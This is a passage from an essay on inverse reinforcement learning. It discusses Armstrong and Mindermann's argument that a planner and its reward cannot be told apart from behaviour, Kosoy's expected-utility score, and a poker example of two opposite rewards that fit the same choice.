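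Penalizing computation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann consider adding the running time, or its logarithm, to the length of the programs. A planner that ignores the reward runs as fast as the policy itself, so its pair with a simple reward is still among the simplest by this measure. They also consider requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which would exclude the standard degenerate pairs. But using one degenerate pair in some states and a different one in the rest could make both parts complex.

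Kosoy's score can reject the degenerate rewards because it favours a large gap between the policy and the goal rather than a small total for planner and goal. It doesn't count the planner because it assumes that the agent tries to maximise expected utility. Armstrong and Mindermann would call that a normative assumption, one that no observation of behaviour can establish. Under this assumption, we can ask how strongly an agent pursues a goal, but not whether it is trying to achieve the goal or failing to avoid it.

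They illustrate the difference with a poker player, Alice, who can call or fold against Bob. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and thinks her cards are better. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that his cards are better. In this hand, the two rewards are exact opposites, and Alice is rational under both. Someone who could read her decision procedure might see whether it estimates the odds from her cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. But they would also have to know what its variables stand for.
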